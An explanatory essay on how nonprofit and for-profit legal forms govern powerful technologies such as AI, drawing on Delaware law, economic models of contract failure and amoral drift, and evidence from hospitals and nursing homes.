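# Nonprofit and For-Profit Governance of Powerful Technologies: Where Each Fails and Succeeds

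## The two legal forms and the claim made about them

A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it. A for-profit's owners have a right to its profits and usually elect its board. Hospitals, schools and AI laboratories exist in both forms. A common saying is that nonprofits are pure but slow, while for-profits are fast but need guardrails, meaning outside rules or checks such as laws, licences or audits. On this view, an organisation's legal form largely determines how it behaves. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) argues a careful version of this view for companies that build AI.

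The saying depends on the law governing the two forms, which people often get wrong. For the companies now building advanced AI, American law matters most, especially that of Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated.

### Four legal differences

The names mislead most about money. Nonprofits can and often do take in more than they spend (Hwang and Lund, 2025, *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*), though many people think they just break even or live on gifts. The law forbids only distributing the surplus to the members, officers, directors or trustees who control the organisation. Lawyers call this ban the nondistribution constraint, and economists have built a theory of trust on it. The money has to go back into the work. Managers may still draw salaries and limited bonuses, and some have pay packages of $1 million or more. A for-profit's board, by contrast, may pay the surplus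 to shareholders as dividends.

Shareholders also elect the for-profit's directors and can vote them out. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its sitting directors typically choose their successors. Some nonprofits have voting members, but this may change little. At one California foundation, for example, the directors were the only members.

Directors of both forms owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty. Company directors owe these duties to the shareholders. A charity's board owes them to the charity's purposes, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. Because a charity's board doesn't owe these duties to a person who could complain of neglect, enforcement depends heavily on who else is allowed to complain.

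A shareholder can sue a company's directors on the company's behalf, and gains if the shares recover. Usually only a charity's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce its purpose, so the people it exists to help usually cannot. Some states let more people sue. California also allows suits by officers, members, anyone with a property or contractual interest in the charity's assets, and private persons who have the attorney general's permission. The California Supreme Court observed in 1964 that the prevailing view in other jurisdictions also let a trustee, or someone with a special interest, bring a case.

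A charity director who has the right to sue may be unable to use it. Debra Turner, a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation in California, sued her four fellow directors in May 2017 over their handling of a $15 million settlement with the founder's disinherited son. That November the four nominated one another for re-election, nobody nominated her, and she lost her seat. Two courts then ruled against her because she was no longer a director. Chief Justice Guerrero (2023) reversed them in *Turner v. Victoria*, six years after Turner first sued, but decided only that losing her seat did not end her right to sue. Guerrero also noted that when one shareholder in a company loses the right to sue, another can easily step in, whereas a charity's board is small and some of its members will be the defendants.

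That leaves the attorneys general, whose offices, Hwang and Lund write, generally lack the resources and incentives to watch nonprofits closely. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, doubts that attorneys general still have the means or the political will to hold large companies to account. State intervention can still have a large effect. In 2002, Pennsylvania helped stop the charitable trust that controls Hershey, the American confectioner, from selling the company to Wrigley, which had offered $12.5 billion. But Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, whose study Hwang and Lund cite, argue that the intervention left society worse off.

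### How much room a company's directors have

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek to maximise its long-term value for its stockholders, and may weigh other people's interests only as a means to that end (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). A second common error is to think the law compels them to earn every dollar they can. Under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. A board that holds back a dangerous product can say that it is protecting the company's long-run value, and a court will seldom question that explanation.

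Directors have less discretion when control of the company changes hands. Since a 1986 case about the cosmetics firm Revlon, they have had to pursue the highest value reasonably available to stockholders in such deals. But a 2025 amendment to Delaware law protects many of these deals if disinterested directors approve them.

Managers' wide legal discretion allows them to put other goals ahead of profit but does not require them to. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that legal and non-legal norms push managers towards profit even where courts would tolerate other choices. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also summarises an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that boards tend to believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value and act on that belief.

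### Forms in between

Several forms mix the two. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. A mutual, such as a credit union or mutual insurer, is a financial firm owned by its customers, who choose the board. It has no outside shareholders. In a foundation-owned company, a nonprofit foundation holds the controlling votes in a business that may also have ordinary shareholders. Carlsberg, Hershey and the drug maker Novo Nordisk work this way. Hwang and Lund cite figures showing that roughly 1,400 such foundations account for about half of Denmark's research and development. OpenAI and Anthropic each have their own mixed structure.

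Several AI companies have adopted or considered the PBC form, whose name suggests stronger public obligations than the law imposes. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must strike the three-way balance, but they owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance, although in a listed company $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. In an unlisted company worth $100 billion, 2% is about $2 billion. The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to its shareholders.

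A Delaware court applied these rules on 29 July 2026. MPower Financing, a student-loan company and a PBC, was running short of cash and accepted a rescue that let two lenders raise their holding from about 25% of the common stock to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, claiming that the directors should have got a better price. The court dismissed the suit, holding that a PBC's directors need not maximise the price in a change of control because the statute requires them to balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests. Greco and Guarnera stress how strongly the statute protects directors whose decision is informed and disinterested. The plaintiffs complained only about money, not about how the committee weighed the other interests. So the case confirms that a PBC's board *may* put its public benefit ahead of the best price, but does not settle whether anyone could force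 it to. McDonnell and Rozenshtein had already judged that a company could use the form as a pretext while really pursuing profit.

### Four claims inside the saying

"Pure but slow, fast but in need of guardrails" runs together four claims, and each could be true while the others are false:

1. Nonprofits hold to their purpose.
2. Nonprofits are slow to raise money and to act.
3. For-profits are quick.
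4. Outside rules can contain the harm that for-profits do.

The law partly supports the claim about purpose, since no shareholder can remove a nonprofit board for forgoing profit. But the same insulation protects a board that strays through self-dealing, incompetence or, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein put it, a misguided understanding of the mission. When a mission is broad, it is also hard to tell when an organisation has violated it. Frazier remarks that OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, could cover any number of activities and structures. A fair test of the claim needs a narrower purpose, such as an owner's promise not to cut down a forest.

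An organisation can also keep to its purpose without achieving it. *Why anything that can be for profit should be*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a business loses its income if it stops serving its customers, while a charity that lives on donations has to satisfy its donors, who are not the people it serves. The essay gives first-hand examples of nonprofits that produce material nobody reads and keep their funding anyway, though it concedes that a nonprofit which charges for its services avoids most of this problem. One commenter replied that chasing revenue pulls for-profits away from their purpose too, and that it is an open question which problem does more damage. That seems right, and it means that judging whether an organisation is "pure" requires checking both whether it kept its aim and whether anybody was better off for it.

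Slowness also has two parts, difficulty raising money and slowness to act. A nonprofit cannot sell shares, which McDonnell and Rozenshtein expect to put it at a big disadvantage in a field as expensive as AI. Yet Hwang and Lund report that only 1,214 of the 6,093 hospitals in the United States are for-profit and about 1,100 belong to governments; almost all the rest are nonprofits. The lack of shareholders has evidently not kept nonprofits out of that costly industry, but it may still keep them out of one that needs billions of dollars before the first sale. As for slowness to act, McDonnell and Rozenshtein only conjecture that nonprofits "could be overly cautious", and some nonprofits exist to be cautious.

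The same argument in reverse suggests that for-profits are quick, because they can sell shares, offer staff a stake in the gains, and grow on what customers pay. But it predicts only that they will be quick to do what is profitable. A company may launch a product very quickly yet be very slow to fix a harm that costs it nothing, so anyone comparing the two forms has to specify which kind of speed they are measuring.

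Scholars disagree about guardrails. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, whom Hwang and Lund quote as opponents, hold that promises of socially minded governance distract from the laws and regulations that would really protect people. McDonnell and Rozenshtein doubt that conventional regulation is enough for AI, because officials know less than the firms do, firms may win over their regulators, research can move abroad, and a government in an arms race may not want to restrain anyone. Hart and Zingales argue more generally that some harms are hard to separate from the business that causes them, and that it is more efficient not to burn coal than to scrub the pollution from the air afterwards. The disagreement is largely about whether rule-makers can learn enough in time. The saying also rests on the assumption that only for-profits need watching. The ban on paying out a surplus stops a nonprofit's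 controllers from pocketing money, but it does not in itself stop the organisation from hurting bystanders.

### What a powerful technology adds

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction, such as the smoke that a factory's neighbours breathe. Neither nonprofit nor for-profit law gives those neighbours a vote for the board or, as a rule, the right to sue directors for breach of their duties. They have to rely on other protections, such as pollution law and ordinary claims for damages.

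Even shareholders have little power to make directors reduce the harm a company does to others. Investors who hold shares across the whole market lose when one of their companies harms the rest, and the plaintiff in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024) argued that directors should therefore reduce such harm. The court held that directors' duties do not require this. As the title of the CLS Blue Sky Blog commentary *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) indicates, directors may reduce such harm but cannot be forced to.

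A powerful technology can harm millions of outsiders, and some of the harm may be irreversible. Lawsuits, fines and board elections mostly come after the event, so for irreversible harm the useful question about any organisation is who can stop it beforehand. Delay also harms outsiders. McDonnell and Rozenshtein count large benefits to them, such as higher productivity, among AI's externalities, and a slow developer postpones those benefits.

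Competition makes this harder because one laboratory's caution achieves little if its competitors do not slow down. For-profit competitors can also outbid a nonprofit for money and engineers, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein think that a nonprofit that competes with them will probably have to become more like them. If so, an organisation's conduct may depend as much on its competitors as on its charter.

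### What the evidence can show

Economic theory can predict which way each form's incentives push and under what conditions, but not the size of the effect. Statistical comparisons of hospitals, nursing homes and schools can estimate the size, but organisations choose their own form. If for-profit chains settle in richer districts, their results will partly reflect the district. Experiments that assign people at random remove that doubt, though they are possible for only a few questions. Histories of logging, banking and earlier technologies follow organisations over decades, through takeovers and conversions that a one-year comparison would miss. However, each history is a single case, and the dramatic ones attract the most attention. The AI companies match the question most closely but provide the least evidence, because there are only a handful of firms with a few years of history, and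 much of the information comes from the firms themselves.

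## What economic theory predicts

The founder of a nonprofit gives up the right to take out its profits, and the main economic explanation is that founders do this in order to be trusted. Tax relief is also part of the reason in the United States, but only part. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, point out that nonprofits such as the Sierra Club are older than the American income tax, and that volunteers, who get no deduction for their time, supply nearly 40% of the sector's labour.

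### Contract failure

In a 1980 *Yale Law Journal* article, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann offered an explanation for why nonprofits exist. Suppose a donor pays a company to deliver famine relief in a distant country. She will never see the food arrive, so the company could deliver half of it and pay its owners the difference. Hansmann used the term contract failure for situations like this, where buyers or donors cannot judge what they get and a seller can cheat them on quality. A nonprofit could also send half the food, but the nondistribution constraint stops its controllers from pocketing the savings, so they have less reason to cheat. Nonprofits should therefore be common wherever performance is hard to observe, as it is in overseas aid or nursing care. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status*, an article in the *New York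 Law School Law Review*, calls this the best-known account of why organisations use the nonprofit form.

*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that contract failure helps to explain nonprofits that serve donors' needs, but not those that serve their customers. A donor to famine relief pays for something that other people receive, whereas a credit union customer can at least see her own account.

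### A worked example

Glaeser and Shleifer formalized Hansmann's argument in a small model that shows what the constraint does and the conditions under which it works. In the model, an entrepreneur chooses a legal form, sells one unit of a service, collects the price, and only then decides on the quality, q. No court can verify q, so a disappointed buyer cannot sue.

The entrepreneur weighs up three things:

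- **The value of a surplus dollar, d.** In a for-profit he takes the surplus as cash, so d = 1. In a nonprofit he can enjoy it only as perquisites, such as free meals, a better office or a lighter workload. These are worth less to him than cash, so d is below 1.
- **The cost of quality.** The model allows many cost functions. For illustration, let quality q cost q²/2 dollars.
- **The personal cost of falling short, b.** He loses b for every unit by which quality falls below what he promised, through damage to his reputation or because he cares about his customers.

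After he has been paid, he raises quality until a little more would cost him as much as it saves him. At quality q, a small increase costs about q dollars per unit of quality, and that money is worth d × q to him. The increase saves him b per unit, so he stops where d × q = b, or q = b/d. If b = 2, he chooses a quality of 2 in a for-profit, where d = 1, and 4 in a nonprofit with d = 0.5. He is equally selfish and scrupulous in both cases, but he gains half as much from cheating in the nonprofit.

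The constraint only strengthens whatever conscience or fear for his reputation the entrepreneur already has, so if b = 0, the formula gives zero quality under either form.

A selfish entrepreneur might still choose the nonprofit form, because buyers foresee what he will do and pay accordingly. Suppose he promises a quality of 4. Buyers would pay 20 for that quality, less a fixed amount for each unit by which they expect him to fall short. As a nonprofit he delivers 4, collects 20 and spends 8, leaving a surplus of 12 that is worth 6 to him. As a for-profit he delivers 2, and his payoff depends on how much buyers deduct per unit. The table gives his final payoff for three sizes of deduction.

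| What buyers pay | Nonprofit | For-profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 for full quality, less 5 per unit of shortfall | 6 | 4 |
| 20 for full quality, less 3 per unit of shortfall | 6 | 8 |
| 30 for full quality, less 5 per unit of shortfall | 11 | 14 |

The founder chooses the nonprofit form only in the top row, where buyers care a great deal about quality and the business is not too lucrative. (One of the paper's propositions states the effect of buyers' concern backwards, but the discussion and proof agree with the description here.) The bottom row is relevant to any field where founders expect very large profits. Buyers there care just as much about quality, but the profits are too large for the founder to be willing to take them as perquisites.

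All this works only if the entrepreneur cannot collect the price as a nonprofit, then convert to a for-profit and keep the money. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law made the commitment fairly credible because it restricts what a converted firm may do with its profits, though they acknowledged some abuses.

They also expected nonprofit status to matter only where cheaper protections fail. Patients can get a second opinion from another doctor, so doctors do not need to be nonprofits. Changing hospitals is harder, the stakes are life and death, and hospitals take donations, so many hospitals are nonprofits. Diamond buyers rely on certificates from the Gemological Institute of America, which is a nonprofit, presumably to make it harder for diamond sellers to corrupt.

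*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), in the *American Business Law Journal*, finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and argues that it is a mistake to compare what a nonprofit's manager gains from cheating with what a for-profit's manager gains. A lower gain from cheating makes an organisation more honest only if the penalty for cheating does not fall as much proportionally. The worked example gave both entrepreneurs the same penalty, b. If the head of the nonprofit had less to lose by falling short, say b = 1, he would choose a quality of 1/0.5 = 2, the same as the for-profit's.

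The theory is also hard to test. If a court cannot verify a quality, a researcher may not be able to measure it either, and Glaeser and Shleifer suggest this as one reason some studies found no difference between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. They may be right, but since this argument can be used to dismiss null results, the theory needs support from cases where researchers did measure the hidden quality.

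### What the constraint costs

The rule against distributing profits reassures donors, but it also deters investors. Suppose a nonprofit has a yearly surplus of 4 and needs 40 for a new building or a large computer. It has no shares to sell, so without gifts or loans it must save for ten years. A gift of 20 would cut that to five. A for-profit with the same surplus could raise the 40 at once if investors expected the project to repay them.

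Gifts may not fill the gap for long. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a donation improves a nonprofit's quality by making further perquisites less tempting, because a manager who already has a good office gains less from a better one. In the worked example, a gift that lowered d from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise quality from 4 to 5. But an organisation that already has plenty of money gains less from the next gift, so donors in the model give a dollar less for each extra dollar the nonprofit earns elsewhere. Real donors probably react less sharply, though Glaeser and Shleifer cite some evidence that sales revenue displaces gifts. They also cite the economist Burton Weisbrod's finding that private contributions covered 53.5% of American nonprofits' operating spending in 1964 and 23.6% in 1993.

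The constraint can also make an organisation slow to act, because a nonprofit's controllers can legally take perquisites such as shorter working days and less effort. This is a second theoretical reason for the "slow" half of the saying, separate from the shortage of capital. But the model concerns quality and does not estimate how much effort would fall.

A nonprofit has no shareholders who profit when managers waste less money, so someone else must keep managers' perquisites in check. In 1983, Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen examined who monitors managers in such organisations. Glaeser and Shleifer propose a board of people who cannot enjoy the perquisites or do not want them. Donors may be ideal because they want their gifts to reach the cause. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that this may also explain why religious bodies that restrict their members' consumption run so many schools and hospitals.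 The remedy depends on recruitment, however, since a board that stops caring about waste may stay in place for years.

### Cost-cutting that no contract covers

Outside rules are supposed to make up for the stronger temptations inside a for-profit. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) show the limits of such rules. They asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a private contractor, with prisons as their main example. Their model contains no nonprofits, but it is relevant to outside rules because, as they note, a regulation has gaps like those in a contract, since nobody can list in advance every way of doing a job badly.

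Suppose a prison manager could save $10 by hiring cheaper guards. Planning the change would take $2 worth of effort, and the decline in quality would do $9 worth of harm to the public, so society would lose $1 overall. A private contractor keeps the $10 and bears none of the harm, so he gains $8 after his effort and makes the change, which his contract does not prevent. A public manager needs the government's consent, and the two bargain over the $1 left after subtracting the harm from the saving. His half would be 50 cents, which is less than the $2 worth of effort, so he does nothing.

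In the model, public managers do worse at improving things because they gain less from their ideas. Suppose an idea would make a prison better by $10, after running costs, and takes $3 worth of effort. A private contractor offers it to the government for a higher fee and gets half the benefit. That $5 exceeds the $3 of effort, so he goes ahead. The government could replace a public manager and still use part of his idea. If it could capture half the value that way, the manager would bargain over only the other $5 and get $2.50. That is less than the $3 of effort, so he would drop the idea.

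Private provision is always cheaper in this model, but its quality may be higher or lower. Public provision is better when the harm from cutting costs nearly equals the savings and innovation would bring little benefit. Hart and colleagues favour private firms for collecting garbage, where cheaper labour does little harm, and for making weapons, where innovation matters and the buyer can write precise performance requirements. They think prisons, especially maximum-security ones, come close to meeting the conditions for public provision.

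Their evidence from prisons is thin, as they admit. Private prisons cost perhaps 10% less per prisoner, mostly because of lower labour costs. A 15-month comparison in Tennessee counted 214 injuries to prisoners and staff at a private prison, and 21 and 51 at two public ones. The state still rated all three highly, and put little weight on the gap because the prisons may have reported injuries differently.

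The rules in prison contracts were precise about things an inspector could count but vague about decisions that required a guard's judgement. The American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons, had 463 standards. Those on food specified the number of meals, the calories and the time between meals, while the standard on force required guards, in general terms, to use it only when justified and as a last resort.

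Even a clear rule works only if someone enforces it. The company ESMOR ran a detention centre in New Jersey for the federal immigration service, having won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. It hired people who had guarded warehouse goods, which the contract turned out to allow, and gave guards less training than the contract required. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The immigration service had not done all it could to enforce the contract.

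Like a public manager, the head of a nonprofit gains less from cutting costs than the head of a for-profit does. But a nonprofit has no equivalent of the government's power to refuse a harmful change, so the results for public prisons apply only partly to nonprofits.

### Friedman's case for profit within rules

Milton Friedman made the classic argument for leaving social goals out of business in a 1970 article in the *New York Times Magazine*. He argued that a company executive is the owners' employee and should run the business as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. His argument implies a division of labour in which companies make money, governments deal with externalities, and individuals support good causes with their own money.

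Friedman's argument works well for corporate gifts. If a company gives $50 to charity, its shareholders have $50 less, which they could have given to causes they preferred. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept this but disagree with Friedman about cases where the same act produces both the profit and the harm. For example, Walmart once sold high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. A shareholder who objected could donate her dividends to gun-control campaigns, but it might well have been cheaper and more effective for Walmart not to sell the magazines. They also doubt that individuals can always pay to reverse the effects of an oil-drilling project.

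Hart and Zingales also doubt that governments will do their part through regulation. A rule requiring companies to treat workers with dignity is hard to write, and the US Supreme Court's rulings on guns and campaign spending have largely prevented legislators from regulating some subjects. Hart and Zingales keep Friedman's premise that executives should serve the owners. They add that owners are ordinary people, some of whom pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken, and may want their companies to make similar choices.

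### Amoral drift

Even if many shareholders feel this way, companies may not act accordingly. Hart and Zingales explain that market pressure can cause a company to gradually lose its social commitments, which they call amoral drift. The clearest mechanism they describe is a takeover.

Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each if it runs cleanly and $150 if it pollutes, and the pollution does $60 of damage per share to people elsewhere. The clean policy is better overall, because polluting is worth only $90 per share after subtracting the damage. In the model, shareholders who feel responsible for the damage give it a weight between 0 and 1. When voting, a shareholder compares $100 with $150 minus her weight times $60, so she votes for the clean policy if her weight is above 5/6. If every shareholder has a weight of 0.9, each values the polluting option at $96, and they vote unanimously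 to stay clean.

Now a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 a share for as many shares as shareholders will sell him. He announces that if he gets more than half, he will force out the remaining holders at $110. Each shareholder owns so little that her decision will almost certainly not affect the outcome. She therefore hardly feels responsible for it and considers only the money.

| | She sells | She holds |
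|---|---|---|
| The bid fails | $120 | $100 |
| The bid succeeds | $120 | $110 |

Each shareholder makes more by selling, whatever the others do, so they all sell. The bidder then starts polluting and makes $30 a share. The old shareholders have gained $20 a share and outsiders have lost $60. If the shareholders had voted on the offer together, each would have felt responsible and weighed the $20 gain against 0.9 × $60 = $54 of damage, and they would have rejected the offer. A board that expects such a bid may decide to pollute first, so the threat of a bid can be enough to change how a company behaves.

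Nobody has a similar reason to buy a dirty company and clean it up, because the buyer would pay $150 for each share and the cleaned-up company would be worth only $100 a share. This asymmetry depends on the debatable assumption that people feel guilty about harm they cause but get no lasting satisfaction from preventing harm. Hart and Zingales cite an earlier model by David Baron in which donors enjoy giving and socially minded bidders do buy dirty companies to reform them. The drift also disappears if shareholders follow Kant and refuse to do what they would not want everyone to do, though Hart and Zingales observe that most other economic problems would then disappear too.

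Changes in American law have weakened the takeover mechanism. Delaware courts have made it hard for a bidder to force out the remaining shareholders at a price well below its original offer. Many companies have also adopted poison pills, defences that in effect make a bidder win a shareholder vote first. Hart and Zingales accept that drift may be less serious than it was, but they think boards still cause some of it by misunderstanding their legal duty, a mistake fund managers share. Fund managers matter more than they used to because households owned 80% of publicly traded shares when Friedman wrote, but only 27% by the time Hart and Zingales replied to him. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds another source of pressure, employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits.

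Some shareholders have since pushed against this drift. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) reports a dramatic rise in shareholders' engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes in favour of actions that may lower a company's market value. So the drift is best understood as a tendency that shareholders can resist by voting.

A founder can also try to prevent it by keeping special voting shares, writing a mission into the charter, or filling the board with like-minded people who choose their own successors. Hart and Zingales were sceptical about missions in charters, because the business judgment rule shields directors and a breach would be hard to prove. They thought that self-perpetuating boards work well in charitable foundations, which mostly decide whom to fund, but make incompetent managers hard to remove in a company. They were interested in a combination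 of the two, a company owned by a foundation, such as Carlsberg.

In this model, tougher competition can reduce the profit that owners give up by refusing to pollute. Suppose a firm can make 10 units at a cost of $6 each with a dirty method or $8 with a clean one. At a price of $10, staying clean costs its owners $20 in lost profit. If rivals push the price down to $7, the clean method loses money, so owners who refuse to pollute would do better to close the firm, giving up only $10. But workers and managers will resist closure, and Hart and Zingales warn that owners may then vote for the dirty method to keep the firm alive. In a market with only two firms, a clean firm may also lose its customers to a dirtier rival that does more damage than the clean firm would have done if it had polluted. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway.

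### Harm to outsiders

Contract-failure theory explains how people who deal with an organisation come to trust it. In a separate paper on nonprofits, Glaeser lists donors, customers and workers as the people the nondistribution constraint can help protect from cheating, but he does not list outsiders such as people living downwind.

The omission matters because the founder in the worked example chose the nonprofit form when buyers would pay enough extra for trustworthy quality. Outsiders pay him nothing, so he does not consider their fears, however much they stand to lose, unless he happens to care about them. Founders may therefore form nonprofits to reassure customers but still choose the for-profit form where bystanders most need protection.

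The constraint might still help outsiders by accident. Suppose a plant could save $1 million by leaving a filter off its chimney, and the person in charge would give up $700,000 to avoid the guilt of harming the neighbours. An owner who could keep the money would leave the filter off. The head of a nonprofit who valued each dollar of surplus at 50 cents would install it, because the saving would be worth only $500,000 to him.

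That result depends on how the entrepreneur would spend the money. Glaeser and Shleifer's nonprofit entrepreneur spends his surplus mostly on comforts, so he values it at less than cash. Someone who believed deeply in the cause might value a million dollars for a new children's ward as much as a million in cash, or more, and feel justified in leaving the filter off. Devotion to a mission can therefore make a nonprofit more willing to let its work harm people outside it.

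Prisoners are in much the same position as the neighbours, since they neither sign the contract nor choose the prison. In Hart and colleagues' model, public ownership protects them because the prison's manager needs the government's consent before cutting costs, and the government takes the resulting harm into account.

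## Hospitals, nursing homes and schools: comparisons and experiments

Hospitals and nursing homes are good places to measure the gap in quality between nonprofits and for-profits, because thousands of each do the same work under the same regulators and often for the same insurers. A nursing-home resident with dementia can hardly judge her own care or move elsewhere, and Glaeser and Shleifer expected nonprofit status to matter in such cases.

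The gap between nonprofit and for-profit providers is hard to measure, because a hospital with few deaths may give good care or may have healthier patients. Most researchers have tried to adjust for this using patient records. A few have found better methods, and in Liberia the government assigned schools to private operators by lottery.

### Deaths in hospitals

In 2002, a meta-analysis pooling earlier studies of American hospitals became part of a Canadian debate over whether to allow more for-profit hospitals. It covered 15 comparisons, with about 38 million patients admitted between 1982 and 1995. Among adults, the risk of death was 2% higher at for-profit hospitals than at private nonprofit ones (95% confidence interval, 0.3% to 3.8%). If 50 of every 1,000 patients died at the nonprofits, 51 would die at the for-profits.

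Of the 14 comparisons of adults behind that average, six found significantly fewer deaths at nonprofits, one found significantly fewer at for-profits, and seven found no clear difference. The results varied more than chance would explain, and the researchers could not find out why. The one comparison of deaths around birth, which covered 1.6 million patients at 243 hospitals, found a larger gap of 9.5%.

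Staffing may explain part of the difference. When two of the research teams adjusted for staffing measures, such as the share of nurses who were registered nurses, the extra risk at for-profits fell from 6% to 4% in one study and from 3% to 1% in the other.

The main weakness is that nobody assigned patients to hospitals at random. Insurance and billing records describe illness only roughly, so for-profit hospitals might have had sicker patients in ways the records missed. Teaching hospitals could also skew the results, since most are nonprofits, but three comparisons that excluded them still found 1% to 5% more deaths at for-profits.

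The economist Brian Ferguson argued in *A Comment on the Devereaux et al. Meta-Analysis of Mortality* (2002), a critique written for a Canadian Senate committee, that for-profit hospitals earn their slightly higher margins by bringing in more revenue, not by cutting costs. He cited 1993 median margins of 4.9% at for-profits and 3.6% at nonprofits, as well as research by Tami Mark, who found more staff per patient at for-profits in six of the seven years she examined. If he is right, thin staffing is a doubtful explanation for the extra deaths, which would still need explaining.

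Ferguson also complained that the meta-analysis left out studies linking higher profits to lower mortality. But those studies pooled nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, so they cannot show which are safer. They suggest only that a hospital can be both profitable and good, which is compatible with a small average gap between the two types.

Nonprofit hospitals can sell bonds, and in the early 1990s American ones had more than $100 billion in bond debt. Bondholders expect payment even in a bad year, when a company could skip its dividend to shareholders. Ferguson therefore called the idea that nonprofit hospitals are immune to investor pressure "nothing but a pleasant fantasy". Lenders cannot vote out a nonprofit's board, but a nonprofit that needs to borrow has to run a surplus to keep its credit rating.

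Results for particular illnesses can differ from the pooled figure. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that 6.26% of American heart-attack patients at for-profit hospitals died during their first stay, compared with 6.53% at nonprofits. For-profit care also cost about $4,300 less per stay after adjustment. But patients at for-profits were more likely to need an unplanned readmission within 30 days, and more of them were discharged to somewhere other than home. In-hospital death rates leave out patients who die after discharge, so a hospital that discharges patients too early can look safer than it is.

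Nurses' accounts fit the staffing explanation better than Mark's figures do. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* reports that 71% of nurses at for-profits called their staffing unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofits, and that 53% of nurses at for-profits were burnt out, compared with 44% at nonprofits. The staffing figures are opinions, not head counts. Nonprofits did better on average, but they were not doing well either, since more than half of their nurses thought staffing was unsafe.

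*Does Ownership Matter?* (Herrera, Rada and colleagues, 2014) reviewed earlier reviews. According to the summary in *Comparing public and private providers*, it found nine of sufficient quality. Deaths and payments were higher at for-profits than at nonprofits, while other measures of quality and efficiency showed no significant difference. It found no clear differences between public providers and either kind of private provider.

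### Care in nursing homes

The evidence for a gap is more consistent in nursing homes. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with results from 1965 to 2003. All statistically significant comparisons favoured nonprofits in 40 of the studies and for-profits in three. The rest had less consistent results.

They then pooled the four measures that researchers had reported most often:

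| Measure | Nonprofit homes compared with for-profit homes | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Amount or quality of staffing | 11% higher | Yes |
| Odds of pressure ulcers | 9% lower | Yes |
| Odds of physical restraint | 7% lower | No |
| Faults found by government inspectors | 10% fewer | No |

Pressure ulcers are wounds that form when a person lies or sits too long in one position, so they are a fair sign of neglect. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* reports the same review's estimate that the United States would have about 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers, and Canada about 600 fewer, if nonprofits ran all nursing homes. That estimate assumes that ownership causes the whole gap. But nonprofit homes may attract healthier or richer residents, and the 82 studies vary in how well they adjust for this.

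Deaths are easier to count than quality, but earlier research on them produced conflicting results. *Facility ownership and mortality among older adults residing in care homes* describes a 1991 study of 2,500 care home residents in Rhode Island, which found that the probability of dying within six months was 58% lower in for-profit homes. It also describes an Illinois study that found 3% lower mortality in for-profit homes but counted only deaths inside the home. For-profit homes there were more likely to send dying residents to hospital, so more of their deaths went uncounted.

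*Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality*, an Australian study, tracked residents' deaths wherever they occurred. After adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses, the risk of death was 13% higher for residents of for-profit homes than for those of nonprofit homes in the big cities, and 17% higher in nearby regional areas. Residents of the two kinds of home were about equally likely to visit an emergency department or have an unplanned hospital stay, which is a little surprising if poor care explains the deaths. Frailty that the records did not capture could explain some of the difference in mortality.

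Lower quality may come with a lower price, so it is not always a sign of cheating. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used the compulsory inspections of all 10,168 German homes, of which 41% were for-profit. The for-profits scored lower in five of six categories of quality but also charged about 10% less. A family has suffered contract failure if it expected the better care, but not if it knowingly chose a cheaper and plainer home. Inspection scores can't distinguish these cases because they don't measure what families expected.

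### Which services hospitals choose to offer

A hospital can also favour profit by choosing which services to offer. In a 2005 article, Jill Horwitz classed more than thirty services as relatively profitable, relatively unprofitable or variable in profitability, and checked which ones each urban acute-care hospital in the United States offered between 1988 and 2000. For-profit hospitals were the most likely to offer the profitable services and government hospitals the unprofitable ones, with nonprofits often in the middle. For-profits also responded more than the other two types when a service's profitability changed.

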